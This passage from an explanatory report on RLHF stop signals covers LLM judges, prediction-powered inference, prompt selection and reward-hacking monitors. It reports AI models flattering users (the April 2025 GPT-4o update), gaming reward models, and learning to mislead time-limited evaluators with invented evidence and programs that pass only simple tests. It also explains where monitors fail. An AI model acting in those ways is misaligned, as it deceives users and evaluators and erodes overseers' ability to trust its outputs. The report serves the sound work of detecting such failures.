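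The account of Olmo 3 that Lambert quotes shows roughly how long automatic evaluation takes. For one stage, the team trained with four different settings for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Lambert also notes that the team chose a final checkpoint with better math, coding and reasoning scores over checkpoints that did best on chat tests judged by language models. A human win rate on ordinary conversations might have favored a different checkpoint, so a team has to decide before training how much weight to give the win rate.

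*CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that keep improving after release. A new version must first match or beat the old one on a combined automatic score. It is then tested against the old version on live traffic, and finally a person must approve it before full release. The scoring step is lenient because a slightly worse version will still match or beat the old score nearly half the time by chance. The later steps can catch some of these errors, and the previous version stays available as a fallback.

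## Can automated judges or better-chosen prompts reduce the human comparisons needed?

Automated judges help only a little. In theory, a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time could save about 13% of the human comparisons, but the gain was only about 2.5% in a recent test on real preference data. Choosing prompts carefully saves many comparisons if quality falls on only a few kinds of prompt, but almost none if it falls evenly. Using cheap automatic monitors to trigger human ratings could save much more than either method, but a decline the monitors miss may go unchecked for the whole run.

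### How a judge and a few people can share the work

A language model can compare two answers for less than a cent, but its choices differ from people's in systematic ways. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct the judge's average error. For a stop signal, it would work like this:

1. Generate answers from both checkpoints to a large set of prompts.
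2. Have people compare the answers to n of these prompts, drawn at random.
3. Have the judge compare the answers to the same n prompts and to N others.
4. Combine the resulting win rates for the new checkpoint:

estimated win rate = Yₙ + λ(J_N − Jₙ)

Here Yₙ is the human win rate on the n prompts, Jₙ is the judge's win rate on the same prompts, and J_N is the judge's win rate on the N other prompts. The weight λ sets how much the judge's win rates affect the estimate.

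Suppose people pick the new checkpoint's answer on 46% of 540 prompts and the judge picks it on 52% of the same prompts, so the judge overrates the new checkpoint by an average of 6 points. On 5,400 other prompts, the judge picks it 54% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 54% minus the 6-point error, or 48%. With λ = 0, the estimate is the human win rate of 46%.

The term in parentheses corrects for luck in the choice of prompts. The judge's win rate is 2 points lower on the 540 prompts than on the others, which suggests that those 540 happened to be slightly unfavourable to the new checkpoint. The judge's bias appears in both of its win rates, so it cancels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

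A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier, so the choice of the weight λ matters. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the share of the time people prefer the new checkpoint when the judge picks it, minus the share of the time they prefer it when the judge doesn't. If these shares are 68% and 32%, the best λ is 0.36. With 5,400 extra prompts, it is about 0.33, and the estimate in the example becomes 46.7%.

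Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give the variance of the estimate at the best weight. It equals the variance of the human win rate alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. With an unlimited supply of judged pairs, the factor falls to 1 − ρ². The number of human comparisons needed falls by the same factor.

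If people and the judge each pick the new checkpoint about half the time, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is how often the judge agrees with a person. The table shows the best case for a check that would otherwise need 618 comparisons.

| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation ρ | Human comparisons saved | Comparisons still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 590 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% | 540 |
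| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 460 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 400 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 220 |

An automated judge saves few human comparisons because the saving depends on the square of its correlation with human judgments. Giving the judge full weight reduces the variance only if agreement is above 75%. At 68% agreement, it would raise the variance by 28%.

The last two rows may be unattainable because people disagree. If two raters agree 73% of the time, the correlation between their choices is 0.46. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people prefer each answer couldn't reliably predict a single rater's choice, so ρ² could not exceed 0.46, and the check would still need at least 330 human comparisons. On the hardest pairs in the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, where agreement was about 65%, no judge, however good, could save more than about 30% of the human comparisons.

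If the judge agrees with humans 68% of the time and rates ten pairs for each pair that humans rate, it replaces about 70 human ratings. At the prices given earlier, those ratings cost $70 to $700, and the judge's verdicts cost up to about $60.

### What judges save on real preferences

The best evidence on the size of the saving comes from *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* by van der Laan and van der Laan (2026). They hid most of the human labels in a public dataset of human choices between model answers, then estimated each model's win rate from the remaining labels and automatic scores. The best-performing simple method reduced the mean squared error by 2.4% with 100 human labels and by 2.6% with 400. A gain of that size would cut a check from 618 comparisons to about 603.

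Using the scores without adjusting their scale made the estimated win rates useless. With 100 labels, the mean squared error rose from 0.001425 to 0.495, which means the typical error rose from about 4 percentage points to about 70. The scores came from reward models, whose units are arbitrary. If a model's scores range over tens of points and the outcome ranges from 0 to 1, giving the scores full weight makes them dominate the human labels. Some reward models caused far larger errors than others, so the average of 0.495 is a poor guide to the error from any particular one.

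The remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts human choices from the scores, using the labeled pairs, and average its predictions over all the pairs. With large samples, this gives almost the same answer as choosing the best λ. Van der Laan and van der Laan also tried a method that can fit any rising curve, which is more flexible but needs more data. In simulations with only 20 labels, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 81–87% of the time. The intervals should be more reliable in a check with hundreds of human labels.

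The gain was larger, about 10%, on a second benchmark where the task was to identify correct answers to questions such as mathematics problems. The gain was probably larger because correctness depends less on taste. A judge's performance on such questions may therefore overstate its value for measuring preferences.

Xu and Sun had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. Its choices matched people's 68.34% of the time, which would imply a saving of about 13% in human comparisons if the labels were balanced. But Xu and Sun wanted to estimate the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, a strong model that had won 76% of its comparisons. In that model's comparisons, GPT-5.2's choices matched people's 72.05% of the time, though the correlation between them was only 0.18. The best possible saving was therefore about 3%, and the measured gain was marginal.

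An automated judge can agree with people often but correlate weakly with their preferences when one model usually wins. A rule that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with people 76% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 did, but would not have helped estimate the win rate. A team should therefore measure the correlation directly. Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints are usually close to even, so they avoid this problem, but they are also harder to judge.

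Xu and Sun got a much larger improvement by ignoring the judge where it was unreliable. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the text of the prompt and answers, whether GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used the judge's choices only on pairs where the classifier predicted agreement. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the same filter applies to pairs with and without human labels.

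Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs for half of the prompts and is no better than chance on the other half. Its overall agreement is 65%, and using all its choices saves 9% of the human comparisons. Using only its choices on the reliable half, centred around zero, saves 18%, because the other choices add noise and no information. But the classifier needs its own training set of pairs that people have already compared, and it may become less accurate as the answers change during training.

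Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, studied three closer matchups from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 won 52.3% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B. They kept the human labels for a random 10% of each matchup's 414 to 494 comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

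Without human correction, the 90% interval from the judge's choices never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and matchup. With prediction-powered inference at the best weight, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as intended. These intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 points when the judge had full weight.

These results support the correction but show no saving. An ordinary 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 human labels, without a judge, would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' agreement with people, averaged over the pairs each side won, ranged from about 57% to 73%, so the best possible saving ranged from about 2% to 22%. Chen and colleagues estimated these rates from fewer than 50 labels each, so the true range could be narrower.

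### Why a judge may fail when a run goes wrong

All these studies compared finished models. A stop signal has to work while training is changing the answers, and training searches for answers that score well without being better. If the judge shares a weakness with the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, the policy can exploit both, even though it never trains against the judge.

An automatic measure can become less useful as the answers change, even if the policy isn't trained on it. ROUGE, an older measure, is an early example. It scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model they had trained on human feedback. They did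 not use ROUGE in that training, so the policy was not rewarded for exploiting it. As the summaries improved, the remaining differences between them were probably ones that counting shared words could not capture.

If the judge's correlation with human labels disappears, it does little harm as long as the team still collects human labels and chooses λ again at each check. The best λ falls to zero along with the correlation, and the estimate becomes the ordinary human win rate. A team that had cut its check from 618 to 540 comparisons because it expected 68% agreement would then have about 75% power instead of 80%.

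Reusing an old correction can do far more damage. Suppose that early in training, the judge picks the new checkpoint's answer in 75% of pairs where people prefer it and 25% of pairs where they don't. If the true win rate is w, the judge's win rate is 0.25 + 0.50w. The team could solve for w at later checks without collecting more human labels.

Suppose the policy learns a style that appeals to the judge but not to people, and the true win rate falls to 45%. The judge now picks the new answer in 85% of pairs where people prefer it and 35% where they don't, so the judge's win rate is 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 57.5%. The old equation gives an estimated true win rate of 65%, so a run that should stop appears to be making its best progress so far.

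The judge in this example still tells the two kinds of pair apart as well as before, with a 50-point gap between its two rates, but its bias has changed by 10 points. The old equation divides by 0.50, so it doubles that change into a 20-point error. The error would be even larger with a less discriminating judge. Fresh human labels would reveal the new bias, and prediction-powered inference would remove it.

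Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind of reversal, although between two different models rather than two checkpoints. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The shared correction was badly wrong because the judges were much worse at recognising errors in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

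Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 to 15 points. The judges were so poor on Gemma's answers that Fiedler advises treating every estimate in that comparison with caution. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear lead, even though the judges' measured quality did not differ significantly between the models. A test for a change in judge quality can therefore miss one large enough to matter in a close comparison.

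Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, so the judge's errors may vary less between them. But when the margins between checkpoints are small, small changes in those errors matter more. The safe procedure is to collect human labels on every checkpoint the team tests and calculate the correction from those labels alone.

The same labels can also reveal a failing judge. With 540 labels, the measured agreement rate has a standard error of 2 points, so a fall from 68% to 60% would be easy to detect. Such a fall suggests that the answers have changed in ways the judge can't assess reliably, and the reward model may have the same problem.

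### Does it help to choose the prompts?

Lee proved that concentrating on the most informative prompts can't reduce the number of comparisons much if the difference between two models is similar across all kinds of prompt. In that case, sampling each kind in proportion to its share of the whole is within a constant factor of the best way to divide the comparisons.

The proof is about the worst case. Suppose half of the prompts are factual questions and half are requests for advice, and the team doesn't know which half has declined. Splitting 618 comparisons evenly puts 309 on each half, while an 80/20 split puts 494 on one and 124 on the other. If the decline is in the half with 124, the team gets only 40% as much evidence of it as an even split would provide. Any uneven split gives some kind of prompt fewer comparisons than an even split would, which makes a decline there harder to detect.

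Sampling in proportion also makes sense because win rates near 50% have nearly the same variance for every kind of prompt, so extra comparisons on one kind do little to make the overall average more precise. Fixing the mix of prompts in advance instead of leaving it to chance still helps slightly. It saves about 4% of the comparisons if win rates differ between kinds of prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points.

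The exception is a decline concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. For this case, Lee proposes a two-stage design. The team first divides a small number of comparisons equally among all the kinds, then uses the rest on the kinds with the largest margins.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt, and the new checkpoint's win rate has fallen to 20% on one of them but is still 50% on the other nine. The overall win rate is 47%, so an ordinary check needs about 1,720 comparisons for 80% power. Lee's guideline for the first stage comes to about 23 comparisons per kind, or 230 in total. The affected kind would usually stand out, and 30 fresh comparisons on it would be enough to confirm the drop, bringing the total to about 260.

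The first stage requires many comparisons when there are many kinds of prompt. With 20 kinds, the guideline of about 30 comparisons each brings the first stage to about 600. That is nearly as many as an ordinary check uses, and the win rate for each kind still has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Lee recommends the design only when the budget is large and the strongest kinds carry much more signal than average. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench mostly lacked such concentration, though MT-Bench sometimes showed it.

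A signal from the two-stage design means that quality has fallen on one kind of prompt, though average quality may have risen. The developers need to decide before the run whether such a drop is a reason to stop.

A simpler option is to use curated prompts from the start. Lee found that the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena as in the curated MT-Bench, and argues that curated prompts reduce noise and make differences easier to detect.

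A curated prompt set reduces the number of comparisons needed only if it makes the margin larger. The 1.5-fold difference doesn't mean that a curated set needs a third fewer, because variation between prompts doesn't raise the number when each comparison uses a new prompt. Lee's evidence that curated sets have larger margins is mixed. Lee's text says that margins are larger in MT-Bench, but the median and 10th-percentile margins given earlier are both smaller there. Those figures cover different sets of model pairs, so they don't settle the question.

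Curated prompts can increase the margin if the team knows where to look. If requests for advice make up half of all prompts and quality has fallen only there, a 40% win rate on advice gives an overall win rate of 45%. Detecting the decline then takes 618 comparisons on all prompts, or 155 on advice alone. But a check on advice alone will miss a decline in the other half, however many comparisons the team buys. Lee suggests curated prompts for comparing versions on a limited budget and open-ended prompts for learning how a model will do in actual use. A stop signal serves both purposes, so a team that relies on a curated set should also run an occasional check on ordinary prompts.

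### Automatic triggers for human checks

An automated judge reduces the number of human comparisons needed for each check by a few percent, while a monitor that shows when a check is needed could eliminate most checks.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose such a monitor in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps only the information needed to predict human preferences. They found that reward-hacking answers, which exploit errors in the reward model, lie far from ordinary answers in this compressed form.

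The monitor works in four steps.

1. Collect answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and record the average and spread of their compressed forms.
2. During training, measure how far each new answer lies from that average. The measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation as larger if the original answers varied little in that direction.
3. Calculate how often an original answer would be at least that far away by chance, and flag the new answer if the probability is below a threshold such as 1%.
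4. Track the share of new answers that step 3 flags.

If the answers haven't changed, about 1% should be flagged, and a rising share suggests that reward hacking is getting worse. Miao and colleagues propose using the share to tune training settings and to stop a run early. Calculating the share requires no human ratings, so a team can do it on thousands of answers at every checkpoint. With 2,000 answers, even a rise from 1% to 2% would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The 1% figure assumes that the compressed forms are normally distributed, so a team should first measure the share on fresh answers from the original model.

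Miao and colleagues saw the same pattern in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Hacked answers were clear outliers, while most other answers from the trained models stayed close to the originals. The pattern did not appear in a standard reward model, so a team would have to train the special reward model.

The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4, not people, decided which answers were hacked, based on a list of common patterns. The results show that the monitor can find problems GPT-4 recognises, but not whether it can find the point at which people begin to like the answers less. The compression may also discard signs of a new fault if the fault involves something that made no difference in the preference data. Some declines also occur while the policy is still extremely close to its starting point, as the fall in accuracy did in the legal reasoning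 run described earlier.

Because of these limits, the monitor is better used to trigger human checks than to stop training by itself. Suppose it goes off at 10% of checkpoints where quality has held and 80% of those where quality has dropped. If the team runs a 618-comparison check only when the monitor goes off, it would stop at 0.5% of checkpoints where quality has held, because both the monitor and the check have to be wrong. Limiting false alarms to 5% over ten checkpoints requires that rate, which would take 1,168 comparisons per check without the monitor. In a run where quality stays the same, the team would buy an average of about 62 comparisons per checkpoint.

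Running human comparisons only when an automated monitor flags a drop lowers power. If the monitor and the human check each detect 80% of drops, together they detect 64%. The real loss may be greater because the monitor's misses are not random. A human check that misses a decline by chance may catch it at the next checkpoint, when the drop may also be larger. But if the monitor can't detect a certain kind of decline, it will probably miss it at every checkpoint, and the team will never run the human comparisons.

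Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm a bad release would do. In the earlier example of a 21-day run, ten scheduled checks cost $16,000 with $1 comparisons or $70,000 with $10 comparisons. Using a trigger to reduce these to two checks saves $12,800 or $56,000. As before, suppose 30% of runs overoptimize, scheduled checks would catch 80% of these, and the pre-release evaluation catches half of the declines that reach it. The table shows the largest share of otherwise detectable declines that the trigger can miss before the expected losses exceed the saving, ignoring the cost of false alarms.

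| Harm from a bad release | Tolerable misses, $1 comparisons | Tolerable misses, $10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 46% | Any share |
| $1 million | 10% | 45% |
| $5 million | 2% | 9% |

In the top right cell, the scheduled checks cost more than they are worth, so the team loses nothing on average by dropping them. In the bottom row, the trigger has to be nearly perfect, and nobody has measured how often this kind of monitor misses a decline that people would notice.

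A team can guard against declines the monitor misses by keeping a few scheduled checks and using the monitor to add others. A missed trigger then delays the signal until the next scheduled check instead of letting the run continue to the end. The scheduled checks can be infrequent, since in the earlier example five checks of 1,000 comparisons detected a decline almost as quickly as ten checks of 500. They also provide the human labels needed to estimate the monitor's error rate.

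## Which failures can a human win rate miss?

A human win rate measures what raters prefer, so it can miss faults that they like or do not notice. It can also miss faults that affect too few prompts to change the average noticeably. More comparisons cannot reveal a fault that raters like, and they are an expensive way to find a rare one. Targeted tests, expert review and longer judging time can catch some of these failures, but they cost money and sometimes produce false alarms.

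### Why a larger sample can confirm the wrong answer

Sampling error comes from judging a limited number of pairs, so it shrinks as the team buys more comparisons. Bias doesn't shrink, because it pushes every sample in the same direction. Rater errors that favour one checkpoint can make a drop look like a rise. Random errors affect both checkpoints equally, so they can only hide part of the drop.

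Suppose the new checkpoint gives the better answer on only 45% of prompts, but writes more confidently than the old one. When its answer is better, raters choose it 90% of the time. When the old answer is better, they choose the old one only 80% of the time. The new checkpoint's win rate is then

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 51.5%

With unbiased raters, a check of 618 comparisons would detect this drop 80% of the time. With these raters, the same check gives a stop signal less than 1% of the time and shows a significant improvement 18% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance of wrongly finding a significant improvement rises to 91%. At these error rates, any real drop smaller than about 7 points appears as a rise in the measured win rate.

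### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and choices between side-by-side answers, so they include something close to a human win rate. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and no evaluation before release tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable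 results and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

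This decision was about releasing a finished update, but a rule for stopping training based on the same user preferences would probably have let the run continue. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to clear it for release.

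The testers were right this time, but one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are false. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. A team that stopped training whenever a tester felt uneasy might stop many good runs.

### How much do people favour agreement?

In most comparisons, people favour the more agreeable answer only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human choices. They included only conversations in which the user made a claim. The last column below excludes pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

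| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Much of this preference is reasonable, since a good answer agrees with a user who is right, but it is worrying when the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. This implies that it won at least 61.7% of the time when the answers differed in agreeableness. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on the judges and their task.

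Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman as suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. A team can easily give raters other people's prompts instead, but the raters may then know less about what the user needed.

Experiments with live conversations show a larger conflict between approval and accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

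In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the baseline. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. Either way, the less reliable version could have had the higher win rate.

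*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar preference in two studies, where participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. People may not realise that they are rewarding sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a recent finding by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice it.

A rater who compares two answers for a minute doesn't see their later consequences, which can also change whether users approve. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgments. It stayed above average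 when users had come to hold distorted beliefs, perhaps because they still held them.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

Raters can also be fooled about facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on judgments of similar answers.

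| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models had learned to invent convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which suggests they had not become careless.

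Adding raters and taking a majority vote would make them approve wrong answers more often. If each rater has a 65.1% chance of approving a wrong answer and their errors are independent, a majority of three would approve it 72% of the time.

Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the model saw so little of each passage that about 88% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the reward model saw none of the passage. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound convincing instead. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

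Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that they had meant the reward models to be flawed and that truncated text is common in practice. The size of the effect in the table is therefore a poor guide to the effect in a well-run project. The human results still show that people working under a time limit can approve more answers when the answers are no better, which would register as progress in a stop signal based on their approval.

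### Length and formatting

Presentation affects votes even when nobody is misled about facts. In 2024, LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, began publishing rankings adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides the best recent estimates of this effect, based on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's public arena.

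One analysis used a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for differences in presentation between the two answers. After accounting for which models wrote the answers, it found that one standard deviation more bold text than the opponent raised an answer's odds of winning by 11.0%, and one standard deviation more length raised them by 8.3%. Together, these differences would multiply the odds by 1.20, so an answer with both would win 54.6% of comparisons against an otherwise equal one. If the effects are causal, a checkpoint that drifted this far toward long, heavily formatted answers could hide a quality drop worth 4.6 points of win rate. That is almost the whole drop that a check of 618 comparisons is designed to detect.

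Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ less in length and formatting than the models in a public arena, but a reward model that favours length can widen the length gap during a run. A team can fit the same kind of statistical model to its own comparisons and estimate the win rate for answers of equal length and formatting. This works badly if one checkpoint's answers are nearly always longer, because few pairs are equal in length.

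The adjusted figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because longer answers may be more complete, and the adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias. In the French data, full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more ranks, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. For a stop signal, a large gap between the raw and adjusted win rates is a reason to read the answers before trusting either number.

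Careless voting may account for part of the effect. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that some of the arena's users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

### Judgments about harm

A panel's errors about harm may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They called a rater inconsistent when the rater's scores for two very similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. In one extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

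The more consistent half of raters rated content about 13 points more harmful, and filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, filtering would have left the average about the same. Adding more raters of the same mix would only measure the more permissive average more precisely. The raters judged single prompts rather than choosing between answers, so the effect on a win rate could be smaller. The study also doesn't establish that the stricter verdicts were correct.

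Expert raters may not share a clear standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the answers, and the figure ranged from 9% to 30% on individual scales. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention disorders, even though the guidelines for attention disorders are less prescriptive.

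The psychiatrists disagreed because their principles differed. One gave a high mark for professional boundaries only when the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. An average of their scores represents neither standard, so a team has to choose its standard before it can say whether a checkpoint has become worse.

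### Rare failures

A serious fault may affect so few prompts that it hardly changes the win rate. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, except that on 1% of prompts the new one gives a terrible answer and always loses. The new checkpoint's win rate is then 0.99 × 50%, or 49.5%. Detecting this half-point drop with 80% power takes about 62,000 comparisons. If the new checkpoint also improves slightly and wins 51% of the remaining prompts, its overall win rate is 50.5%, and no number of comparisons will give a stop signal.

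Reading answers one by one is a much more efficient way to find a rare failure than measuring a win rate. If 1% of answers contain the failure, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

| Share of prompts affected | Win rate | Comparisons to detect the drop | Random answers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 618 | 29 |
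| 1% | 49.5% | 62,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 49.95% | 6.2 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 49.995% | 618 million | 29,956 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many comparisons, but only ten times as many answers to read. At $1 each, reading 300 answers costs $300, while 62,000 comparisons cost $62,000.

This calculation assumes that raters recognise the failure when they see it. If they never do, a larger sample won't help. If they approve 65% of bad answers, as evaluators did in one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, they need to see about 850 answers instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing a failure that occurs in 1% of answers.

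A single failure also doesn't show that training caused the problem, because the old checkpoint may fail in the same way. Suppose the new checkpoint fails on 1% of prompts and the old one never does. Showing a difference at the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power takes about 670 answers from each checkpoint. If the old checkpoint already fails on 0.5% of prompts, the number rises to about 3,700. Both numbers are still far below 62,000.

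### What to add to the win rate

#### Targeted tests

A targeted test concentrates on prompts where a known fault would appear. In the study by Naveed and Fain, the accuracy-first version beat the baseline by 22 points on questions asked under pressure, but users were more satisfied with the baseline. Asking each version about 50 such questions would usually reveal a difference that large.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test of this kind for sycophancy, with 3,298 messages that invite a model to agree when it shouldn't. An automatic grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples they checked. Grading the full set once costs about $33 at one cent per verdict, but could cost over $1,000 with a more expensive grader.

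A grader that is wrong 8% of the time will report some sycophancy in a model that has none, so an absolute limit would cause false alarms. Comparing the new checkpoint with the old one on the same messages avoids this if the grader's errors affect both equally, which people can check by reviewing a sample of its verdicts on each.

Each test that can stop a run also uses part of the allowance for false alarms. Splitting a 5% allowance equally between a win-rate check and one targeted test increases the number of comparisons the win-rate check needs from 618 to 785. With ten targeted tests, the allowance for each is very small, so a team may prefer to investigate a poor result before deciding whether to stop the run.

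The main limit of these tests is that somebody has to think of the fault first. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it.

#### Expert review

Experts can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. If each answer takes five minutes and an expert earns $90 an hour, reviewing 300 answers costs $2,250. If three experts each review every answer and attend a 90-minute session to align their standards, the total is about $7,200, which is more than the ratings cost in an ordinary check at $10 per comparison.

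False alarms are the larger problem. An expert who wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 200 has a 78% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 300. Requiring a second expert to confirm each flag lowers the chance of a false alarm to below 1%, provided the second expert's mistakes are equally rare and independent of the first's. Confirmation does not help when the experts apply different standards. Using the strict psychiatrist's scores in the study by Jafari and colleagues, a rule that stopped training at any boundary score of 2 would have stopped almost every run.

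A better rule is to have each expert judge a blind mix of answers from the old and new checkpoints, then compare that expert's flags for the two. A strict expert will flag many answers from both, so only an increase counts against the new checkpoint. For a vaguer concern, such as a feeling that the tone is wrong, the team can use the review to design a targeted test and pause a release until the result arrives.

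#### Longer judging time

Giving raters more time helps when they could recognise a fault but don't have time to find it. At $50 an hour, 618 comparisons cost about $515 if each takes one minute and $5,150 if each takes ten. The $5,150 could instead buy 6,180 one-minute comparisons, which would reduce the minimum detectable drop from 5 points to 1.6. Slower judging is a better use of the money if it removes a bias of several points, as in the example at the start of this section. Slower judging adds no false alarms if the threshold stays the same and the raters have no bias against the new checkpoint.

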